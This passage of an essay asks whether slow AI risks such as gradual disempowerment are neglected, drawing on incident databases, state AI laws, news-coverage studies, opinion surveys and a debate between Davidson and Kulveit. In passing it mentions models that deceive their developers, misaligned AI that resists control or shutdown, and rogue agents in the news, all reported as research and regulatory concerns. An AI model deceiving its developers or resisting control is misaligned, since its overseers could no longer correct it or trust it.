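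If doctors at a hospital slowly became worse at finding tumours, AIAAIC's definition would exclude the decline because it wasn't sudden. The OECD's definition could include it as a series of events that injured patients. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit under the OECD's definition because nobody in the benefits agency breaks a law or damages property. Someone would have to argue that the change harmed a community.

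The OECD also has a category for hazards, defined as anything that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). This definition could cover many slow harms, but the OECD's monitor finds its cases by scanning the news, so it will miss hazards that journalists don't write about.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the other two databases. They warn that these databases are unlikely to include harms that build up over time, because both treat an incident as a single event. They left out the OECD monitor, partly because its definition is broader and partly because software compiles it, whereas people review the entries in the other two.

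They also decided not to treat any incident as a sign of a slower harm. If an image generator copied an artist's work, they recorded a copyright violation and didn't guess whether such copying would make artists' work less valuable over the years. This kept speculation out of their data, but it also meant that they couldn't record a slow harm through the incidents it caused.

Leaving cumulative harms out of the databases could affect one of Li and colleagues' main findings, that most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves, such as victims of deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings). They point out that cumulative harms such as weaker critical thinking may fall mostly on users. If the databases recorded those harms, users might look much less safe.

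One gradual problem did get into the data. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission forms. The closures could be reported as incidents because they happened on particular dates and readers heard about them. If editors had kept the forms open and read each story a little less carefully as submissions grew, there would have been no incident to report.

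*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The monitor's broader definition may partly explain its large share, but its automatic news scanning would also find more incidents of every kind. Only one record gave a range of years instead of a date or a single year.

Another record concerns a 14-year-old who talked to a companion chatbot for several months and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues note that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. They classed the case as loss of life. The months of growing attachment were recorded as part of an incident only because the teenager died.

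Databases can include a widespread harm once somebody has counted it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two reports for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimate covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nine of the 12 were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all the estimated cases must come from the other three, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

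This doesn't mean chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how many people use AI and how readily they report harm, as well as on how often AI harms them. They also find that databases built from news contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few chronic, diffuse ones.

AI companies can't easily fill this gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They argue that some diffuse harms may be discovered only if the people affected report them. But those people, like the benefits agency's claimants, may not know that anything went wrong. An outsider who suspected a problem would need the agency's internal records, and Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary databases usually lack such sensitive records.

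### Legal thresholds and company rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control.

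New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate bill amending the act has the same thresholds and also requires "a single incident".

A single AI-assisted attack that killed sixty people would pass the threshold, but sixty deaths over three years, each at a different hospital that relied on the same faulty model, probably would not. Even if a court treated those deaths as one incident, they would probably not qualify, because the model would have done none of the things on the list.

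Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawmakers were therefore willing to require reports before anyone was hurt, but they still tied the requirement to an event. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

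The European Union's AI Act has similar deadlines for reporting "serious incidents", ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other cases. A deadline has to run from a particular day. For a slow harm, that could be the day the company discovered it, but someone would first have to look for it.

Other rules name the risks that developers must assess. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have frameworks of their own, which they revise from time to time. The 2025 versions concentrate on these risks:

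| Document | Main risks |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research |
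| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that automates AI research; misaligned AI that resists control |

Two of these are less like undramatic risks than they sound. In the Code, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The benefits agency never loses control in this sense, because the minister can still shut its system down. "Harmful manipulation" means using a model to strategically distort people's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that gives students correct answers isn't manipulating them, though they may learn less.

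The Code leaves some room for slow harms. Companies must also consider other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and public mental health. But each company decides for itself whether its model poses such a risk, whereas it must always assess the four risks in the table.

OpenAI's framework is unusually open about how the company chose its risk categories. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual disempowerment could meet the last criterion, since people might be unable to reverse it, but it would less easily qualify as measurable.

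### Why a rule may need a measurable harm

A court cannot fairly punish a company for breaking a law unless the company knows what the law requires. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition of an incident determines who has which duties and who is liable, so a vague definition creates practical problems. If reading scores in a country fell by three points over five years while students used chatbots from six companies, the companies would not know which of them had to report this, or when. A regulator could accuse any company it disliked, and cautious companies might report every bad exam result.

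This is a good argument for requiring measurement, but not for requiring a single event. Radiation laws limit a worker's total annual dose, even if no single exposure would do noticeable harm, and air pollution laws limit annual averages. Regulators can set these limits because they have instruments to measure the dose or the pollution and because scientists have linked both to disease.

Courts have also sometimes allowed claims without proof of exactly who caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women blamed their cancer on a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy years earlier. Many companies had sold the drug, and the women could not tell which one had made the pills their mothers took. California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, with each liable in proportion to its share of the market.

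Harm from chatbots is harder to trace than harm from pills. A student may use several chatbots, have a poor teacher and sleep too little, and no doctor can diagnose a loss of judgement caused by AI. Lawmakers may be leaving such harms out of legislation for now because they could not enforce a rule against them. That would justify the lack of a penalty, but not a lack of research.

### How many deaths a slow disaster needs

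Incident databases depend heavily on news reports, and news outlets cover some kinds of events more readily than others. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10% of them. For each kind of disaster, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how many deaths would give it the same chance of coverage as an otherwise similar volcanic disaster that killed one person.

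| Disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed per volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | About 30% | 1 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of 40,000 for droughts, but its own table shows that this belongs to food shortages.

The numbers are so large partly because, according to the estimates, doubling the number of deaths raises the chance of coverage by only about four percentage points. A kind of disaster that interests the networks less therefore needs many doublings to be as likely to get coverage, and 15 doublings turn one death into more than 32,000. The figure for food shortages is also very uncertain. Moving the underlying estimate by one standard error, either up or down, would change the ratio about fivefold, to roughly 7,500 or 200,000.

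The method may also exaggerate the gap, because researchers need a start date even to study how the news treats slow disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg mainly looked for stories from two days before a disaster to 40 days after it began. This window works for an earthquake, but a famine may get most of its coverage months after its official starting date.

More recent evidence has the same weakness. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of a country rose by 7.4% on average in the three days after an earthquake there, but they found no reliable rise after droughts, extreme temperatures or floods. Many floods are sudden and easy to film, so a disaster's speed can't fully explain the difference in coverage.

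News coverage can affect which disaster victims get aid. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The American networks ignored the storm, and its victims received no American government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, another storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered it, and the American ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, which released aid.

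Two storms are weak evidence, but the larger pattern is similar. A disaster during the Olympic Games had to kill about three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of receiving American relief. The Games leave less time for a disaster in a half-hour news broadcast, even though they don't make it any less vivid.

Droughts were among the disasters most likely to receive American relief, along with volcanoes and insect infestations, even though the networks covered only 4% of droughts. They received relief partly because they killed more people per disaster than any other kind. This suggests that officials can respond to a slow harm without much publicity if an agency is responsible for it and they can see how bad it is.

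### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a "creeping crisis" as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and authorities do too little about it. The paper contrasts this with a fast-burning crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which begins suddenly and ends quickly.

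Early events often seem unrelated or manageable. Dutch experts had warned for years about the growing power of drug gangs, and the gangs had already beheaded someone and killed bystanders. Politicians did not make organised crime a priority until September 2019, when Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader, was murdered outside his house in Amsterdam.

A simple version of the availability heuristic doesn't easily explain this example, because a beheading is easy to remember but wasn't enough to prompt action. Boin and colleagues offer several other reasons for inaction. Politicians can deal with only so many problems at once, and some problems will outlast their time in office. Officials may not notice a problem that nobody measures, or may avoid one they can't solve. They may also worry that drawing attention to it will expose their own earlier neglect. Solving a small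 part of a problem can make things worse if everyone then stops paying attention to the rest.

Sometimes a society recognises a danger and decides to live with it. People value cheap antibiotics, for example, even though overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Many people may likewise accept the risks of AI that saves them an hour a day. Accepting those risks is neglect only in the sense of too little effort, and only if the danger outweighs the time saved.

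The definition of a creeping crisis makes it hard to test whether slow threats get neglected. It covers only threats that authorities have not dealt with properly, so it leaves out slow threats that they handled well. For example, the United States began phasing lead out of petrol in the 1970s without waiting for a disaster, though it helped that lead also ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. To find out how often governments fail to deal with slow threats, researchers would need a list that includes the successes.

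Officials who serve short terms can miss a slow decline even if they remember their whole term perfectly. Olson (2016), in *Missing the Slow Train*, writes that political appointees in the American government stay for two years on average. If a public service gets 1% worse every year, each appointee sees it fall by about 2%. After 15 appointees it is 26% worse, although each could honestly have reported that little had changed.

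Olson also lists the availability heuristic among many other biases and social pressures, without estimating how much each one matters. He cites a rough estimate by David Rejeski, then at the Wilson Center, that the public tends not to notice changes slower than 2% to 3% a year. Some AI trends, such as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research, are faster than that.

### Why specialists may look elsewhere

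People who study AI risk for a living are best placed to notice a slow AI risk. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed the paper's argument with such people over about a year and a half. He found that many who engaged well with other arguments about AI avoided this one in similar ways. He calls his account subjective and doesn't present it as his co-authors' view, although some of them had noticed similar patterns.

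He compares one reaction to a shell game, in which a swindler moves a ball between cups so that you never pick the right one. When he explained that people could lose their economic power, his listeners answered that the state would redistribute wealth. When he explained why the state might stop caring about its citizens, they answered that culture and democratic institutions would prevent this. If he raised doubts about culture, they turned back to the economy or the government. He found this especially common among specialists in one of these areas, who relied on the other areas to keep working.

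In another reaction, which he calls a flinch, a researcher would follow the argument about the economy and then change the subject, perhaps to whether AI could ever replace massage therapists. Others thought he was only retelling a familiar story, such as Christiano's account of AI systems that seek influence.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often told Kulveit that the problem could wait. They argued that either future AI will be on our side and solve it, or we are doomed anyway. He objects that powerful companies or governments will probably build that AI, after weaker systems have already made people less important to them. The AI may therefore serve its builders rather than people in general.

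He also suspects that careers contribute to the neglect. AI companies' safety plans mostly deal with technical risks, so their researchers have little to gain from asking what happens to society if everything works. Research funding and professional networks have grown up around the same risks. It is hard to persuade funders to support a proposal that combines economics, political science and the study of culture. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously.

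All this comes from one participant, who believes the argument he thinks others are avoiding. "The state will redistribute wealth" may be an evasion or a good objection. If he treats every objection as avoidance, nobody can show him that he is wrong. His substantive reply is that each institution's need for people weakens at the same time, so none can rescue the others. Whether that is true depends on evidence about institutions, not on his listeners' motives. He ends by admitting that he doesn't know what is really going on.

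One researcher said he had many ideas for technical alignment work and none for gradual disempowerment, so he felt an urge to dismiss the second problem. He still thought it made sense for him to continue with alignment because that work was going well. If everyone in a field makes this reasonable choice, a problem could get almost no attention, even if most of them think it is serious.

### Telling these causes apart from availability

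The effects of institutions and memory are hard to separate because institutions supply much of what people remember. If databases and newspapers report few slow harms, readers will have few examples to recall. Suppose an experiment found that one good example raises people's estimates of a risk. This would show that examples matter, but not why people lacked one.

Researchers could start by sorting the same thousand news stories under AIAAIC's definition and then under the OECD's. If the OECD's definition added many slow harms, they would be missing from AIAAIC's records because of the definition it uses. If it added almost none, the news coverage itself would be leaving them out, and changing the definition would achieve little.

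They could also ask AI researchers in private how serious they consider each risk, and compare the answers with what they work on. If those who consider gradual disempowerment a serious risk still work on something else, their memory for examples is not the obstacle. A funder could then offer generous grants for work on it without trying to persuade anyone that it matters. If many researchers applied and their estimates of the risk had not changed, money and careers would explain the neglect better than availability.

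Comparing officials who serve for different lengths of time could help show whether short terms lead them to neglect slow problems. Federal Reserve governors can serve for 14 years, while many other appointees leave after two. If long-serving officials deal with slow problems better than short-serving ones who have the same information and powers, short terms are part of the cause. If both groups ignore a slow decline that is clear in their own figures, and act only after hearing about a memorable case, availability is the more likely explanation.

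Kulveit's "shell game" argument needs a different test. An economist who expects the state to protect people could list what the state would need to do that, such as tax revenue that doesn't depend on a few AI companies. A political scientist who expects the economy to protect people could list what the economy would need. If each relied on something the other expected to fail, Kulveit would have found a gap in their reasoning. If their conditions were compatible and likely to hold, they had good reason to turn to other risks.

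## Whether slow AI risks are in fact neglected

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 57% of whom rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. Pew asked those people to give their main reason in their own words. If people judged AI only by its most dramatic dangers, the answers would mostly be about killer robots and cyberattacks.

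Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* sorts the answers by theme. The job loss figure comes from an interview about the survey, which the career advice charity 80,000 Hours published on its podcast. The right-hand column multiplies each share by 0.57 to estimate the share of all adults who gave that answer.

| Main reason | Share of those who saw high risk | Share of all adults |
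|---|---|---|
| Lost human skills and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Inaccurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of control over AI | 17% | 10% |
| Misuse, including crime | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |

The availability heuristic concerns what comes to mind, and an open-ended question measures that fairly directly. If a pollster reads out a list of risks, people may agree that they fear something they had never thought about. Here they had to think of an answer themselves, and the most common one was a slow harm. Many wrote that AI makes people lazy or less able to think, which is close to epistemic degradation. This counts against the simple version of the neglect claim, that people don't think of slow harms at all.

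The evidence isn't conclusive. Nearly three-quarters of the worried people gave some other main reason. The survey also asked whether AI would make people worse at creative thinking and relationships, which may have put those subjects in their minds. The themes don't divide neatly into slow and sudden risks either. For example, under "loss of control", which could describe a takeover, Pew quotes a man who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

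People probably named lost skills because they had seen the problem themselves. One teacher wrote that AI was "slowly taking over" children's curiosity and problem-solving, and she may well have been thinking of particular pupils. No database would record a pupil's homework as an incident. A risk can therefore produce no incidents and still give people plenty of examples, so the second step of the neglect claim does not follow from the first.

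The claim may hold better for slow risks that few people see firsthand. Hardly anyone has watched a ministry let AI design its rules, or reviewed code at an AI laboratory. The main themes in the answers Pew collected did not include the risk that governments might stop needing their citizens, or that human checks might become a formality.

### Films as examples

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that a "notable share" of the answers mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She knew that the computer in *2001* goes wrong even though she had not seen the film, but she couldn't remember any film about a sinister smartphone.

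People can find a complete example of an AI takeover only in films and books. If people judged AI risks only by how easily they recall examples, loss of control should have been the most common answer in Pew's survey, but it came third. Films may make a takeover easy to name without making it seem likely, which would fit the finding that people consider where their examples come from.

Some specialists think fiction has too much influence on which risks people discuss. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that most popular stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the real state of the technology. One of them admired the vivid scenarios in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, but added that a risk isn't the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about. This complaint is about how much attention a risk gets, since people can spend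 hours discussing a takeover that most of them consider improbable.

Some fiction depicts slow decline. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and depend on a machine that they no longer know how to repair. In the film *WALL-E* (2008), passengers on a spaceship have let machines do everything for so long that they can barely walk. But both stories lead to a dramatic event. Forster's machine breaks down and the people who depend on it die, while the autopilot in *WALL-E* turns against the captain. Neither story shows much of the generations in which people gave up one skill after another, perhaps because audiences would find that dull.

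The claim that slow risks are neglected therefore can't rest on the idea that only takeover has a memorable example. Its proponents would need to show that takeover stories raise people's estimates of takeover risk, and that stories of slow decline are too rare or too unconvincing to do the same for slow risks.

The comparison may also be changing, since Pew collected its answers in June 2025 and people might answer the same question differently now. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September after warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If real agents keep misbehaving in ways that make the news, people will have partial examples of a takeover that don't come from films. Gradual disempowerment is unlikely to produce comparable examples.

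### When the pollster names the danger

Most questions in the 2026 polls named a danger and asked people to react to it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May survey by Elon University of 1,505 American adults, 69% of whom expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Asked to choose between two statements, 64% said AI would undermine people's sense of purpose and 36% said it would help them find more. Only 15% were confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, and 55% were not.

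These figures are about as high as the 73% who worried about human survival. That doesn't mean Americans consider the risks equally large, because the questions were worded differently and people could say they worried about all of them. Quinnipiac did make people choose between two dangers, and more feared people using AI to do harm (52%) than autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%). Neither option fit someone whose main fear was a slow loss of influence.

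How concerned the public seems about job loss depends heavily on how the question is asked. Only 9% of the worried people in Pew's 2025 survey named it as their main reason. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that when Pew asked all adults directly in June 2026, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The two figures are compatible, because people can expect job losses without considering them the greatest danger. But a researcher who saw only one figure would conclude either that the public had overlooked the problem or that everybody was thinking about it, depending on which figure it was.

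People outside the United States also worry about jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries. Job loss is also an early step in gradual disempowerment, but people who fear losing their wages may never have considered that their government could lose its reason to listen to them.

The annual fear survey by Chapman University in California is more useful for comparing dangers because it ranks AI among many unrelated fears. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), AI harming the political process came third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above cyberterrorism, a classic sudden risk. Marketplace's correspondent described the two AI fears as worries about systemic effects. Some respondents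 might have had such effects in mind, but others may have pictured a single event, such as a faked video of a candidate on the eve of an election.

The same ambiguity affects questions about control. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. A person could support that priority because she fears an AI that escapes from its developers, or because she fears that officials will hand AI one decision after another.

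*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that most Americans were open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely didn't want it to work without human oversight. But people who want a human to review AI's work aren't necessarily worried that the reviews will stop catching mistakes. In its third year with AI, the benefits agency still had a caseworker read and sign every letter, which would probably have satisfied most of these respondents. A pollster interested in the erosion of oversight could ask how often people expect a doctor to notice when the AI is wrong.

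For epistemic degradation, there is some sign that people notice a problem in their own lives. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that many Americans struggle to tell what is true and that fewer than half trust information from government agencies. AI is only one possible cause, since many respondents also thought the political parties rarely based their campaign messages on facts.

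People seem to worry more about others than about themselves. In the Elon survey, 42% of AI users said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and only 8% said it had made their thinking worse. They may be right, or they may be overestimating themselves, as the Turkish students did. Someone who thinks only other people are losing their skills might support limits on chatbots in schools but see no reason to change her own habits. Still, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers.

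Surveys can also miss slow harms because of how researchers write the questions. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans short scenarios, many based on reported incidents, in which a fictional chatbot fails. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often didn't know about problems that arise earlier, such as in how developers collect data.

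The researchers left out one known problem, the resources that AI consumes, because it tends not to appear in a single conversation. This was sensible for a survey built on scenarios, but it meant they couldn't find out whether people had noticed the problem.

### Whether catastrophe headlines lower other worries

Some critics say that talk about extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they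 would be.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

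Even setting aside the headlines' effects, the ratings fit the neglect claim poorly. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing immediate harm, and less likely to do so. They expected the two to have a similar impact if they happened. If vivid scenarios dominated people's judgement, one would expect catastrophe to score higher.

Immediate harms differ from slow structural ones, though. Hoes and Gilardi's examples of immediate harms include biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. A woman turned down for a job because of a biased hiring program has suffered a specific harm on a specific day and can complain about it. Gradual disempowerment lies mostly in the future and would affect institutions before anyone could name a victim. In those respects it is more like a takeover than like biased hiring. If people discount catastrophe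 because it seems speculative, they may discount gradual disempowerment for the same reason, whether or not it is dramatic.

Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an extra set of headlines about slow loss of influence and a question about how likely that loss is. If catastrophe headlines lowered people's estimates, takeover stories would be crowding out slow risks in particular. If the headlines raised those estimates, talk of one danger might be making people more alert to the other.

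An online experiment is also a poor test of competition for attention, because participants can rate every danger as serious, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Policy offers some evidence of how AI risks compete. In May 2023, leading scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Five months later, President Biden's executive order on AI still covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and the effects on workers, alongside risks such as engineered pathogens. Talk of extinction had not pushed present harms off the agenda, but the order is little evidence of whether slow structural risks were ever on it.

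News coverage of slow AI risks may be growing. In October 2026 CBS News ran a story calling gradual disempowerment an AI doom scenario "you've never heard of". The wording suggests that its editors expected the idea to be new to most of their audience, twenty months after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. One story can't establish a trend; that would require counting reports about slow and sudden risks over several years, using the same definitions throughout.

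### What specialists worry about

80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin was surprised that lost abilities and connections came first in Pew's survey. He shares the concern to some extent but wouldn't put it at the top of his list, and he doubted that many people in the AI industry would. He said they mostly hope to empower people, so they don't expect AI to weaken them. If he is right, the public may be paying more attention to one slow risk than the experts.

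His impression is hard to check against Pew's own survey of about 1,000 AI experts. The survey found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, but an expert can be optimistic overall and still consider slow risks the most serious.

Surveys that ask about several risks don't show experts ignoring the slow ones. In the 2026 survey of 272 experts, overreliance ranked higher for concern than for severity. An older and much larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserved. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

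| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Researchers expressed almost the same concern about inequality, which builds up slowly, as about an engineered virus, which could strike within weeks. None of these five is quite gradual disempowerment, though. Rulers who use AI to control their people do so deliberately, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that nobody has to intend. The survey also took place three years ago, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own.

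People who build AI may recognise a slow harm when someone names it and still miss it in their work. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 mostly postgraduate students, nearly all in computing or data science, to rate 12 named risks. The students also rated ten uses of AI without being told the risks. For example, they rated an assistant that manages someone's tasks and routines, which corresponds to the named risk "psychological and cognitive impacts".

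The students were substantially more concerned about the named risks than about the example products. Those in AI-related subjects worried more about named risks than other students did, but recognised less risk in the examples and were more willing to use the products. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because students who gave a useful assistant a low risk rating may have reasonably judged the product as a whole. But slow harms often come from useful products that carry no warning, so a survey of named risks could overestimate how well future engineers would notice such harms.

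Experts also differ. Kulveit describes researchers who already worked on AI risk changing the subject, while Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in general. The first group might concentrate on takeover while the second worries more about misinformation, in which case averaging their views would misrepresent both groups.

### Papers, money and staff

Nobody seems to have published a good count of how much work goes into slow AI risks compared with sudden ones. The closest figures divide research in other ways. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and that there were gaps in research on how AI behaves once people are using it,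 including its persuasive and addictive features.

This fits the claim that slow risks are neglected, since addiction and persuasion work gradually on people who use a product every day. But the gaps also included healthcare and finance, where a model's error can cause an incident within hours. Companies may be neglecting what happens after release in general, rather than slow harm in particular.

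Staff counts have a similar problem. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy. His totals don't separate out the people working on slow risks, and it would be hard to do so. A researcher might develop a tool for reading a model's reasoning to prevent a takeover, but the tool could also help people keep oversight of AI that never attempts one.

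The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a foundation makes 100 grants of equal size. Fifty pay for tools to monitor AI models, 40 for defences against weapons and cyberattacks, and 10 for research on how AI affects the economy and democracy.

| How the monitoring grants count | Slow risks | Sudden risks |
|---|---|---|
| As prevention of takeover | 10% | 90% |
| As protection of oversight | 60% | 40% |
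| Half each | 35% | 65% |

A critic could cite the first row to argue that the foundation neglects slow risks, and the foundation could cite the second in reply. Settling the dispute would require reading the grant proposals and publishing the rule used to classify them. Even then, the share going to slow risks would not by itself show whether they got too little.

Work on each of the three undramatic risks should probably be counted separately. Little work seems to be going into gradual disempowerment, although the main evidence for this is Kulveit's guess about economists. The UK government, through its AI Security Institute, is already working on the erosion of oversight, even though no disaster has forced it to.

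Researchers describe overreliance and the loss of human agency as risks far more often than developers list them among the risks of their own models. Developers might leave them out because these risks depend on how people use a model over months, which is hard to describe in a document about the model itself.

Epistemic degradation attracts far more research, at least on students, but the Stanford review of AI in education found little strong evidence, and none on long-term learning. A researcher can finish a study of one lesson within a school term, but would need a funder willing to wait ten years to find out whether a decade of chatbot use weakens people's judgement.

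## Whether sudden risks deserve priority

Slow risks might get little effort because they deserve little. A foundation that considers an AI takeover more likely, more urgent or easier to prevent than slow risks should spend more on preventing it, even if takeovers are easy to picture only because of films. 80,000 Hours wants more people to study gradual disempowerment, but is very uncertain how likely the problem is and unsure what would help.

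Most of the debate about priorities concerns gradual disempowerment, not the erosion of oversight or epistemic degradation.

### How likely a slow loss of influence is

Tom Davidson, who researches how a small group could use AI to seize power, published rough notes in 2025 after spending a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He concluded that the slow process would disempower everyone only if AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers didn't want. Otherwise most people might lose their influence, but a few owners and officials would keep theirs. He guessed that everyone losing influence to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

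He first argues that people without wages could still own shares, and that AI advisers could invest for them as skilfully as any AI could invest for itself. If AI systems also earned wages, competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy. Governments could tax any wages above that cost.

Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that people would depend on the state more once they had no wages. Davidson asked why, since owners already rely on the state completely. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the paper, answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

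Duvenaud also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they make some people richer than others without moving wealth to AI. Anthropic has since prepared to list its shares, which would let the public invest in it.

On culture, Davidson expected people with money to keep control because AI would have to produce what they wanted to buy. He also thought that anyone who fell for harmful material would visibly do badly, and that others would copy people who were doing well. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want, and gave the example of people in India and Pakistan whose anonymous accounts influence right-wing debate in the United States, although they have almost no economic power. Davidson replied that people would still own the AI systems that make culture.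 People own social media companies today, but these owners still show viewers videos they regret watching, because viewers might otherwise go to a competitor.

Davidson found it hardest to see how the most powerful people could lose control, meaning the few dozen who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Truthful AI advisers would warn these people that they were about to lose power, and the group is small enough to agree on a way to prevent it.

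Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how institutions work. A prime minister or chief executive often serves the institution more than she directs it, and British officials do many things in the King's name that he doesn't decide. A government's AI might similarly serve the government rather than the person at the top. An AI loyal only to the president would avoid that, but it would make the president something close to a dictator, and officials and citizens would resist.

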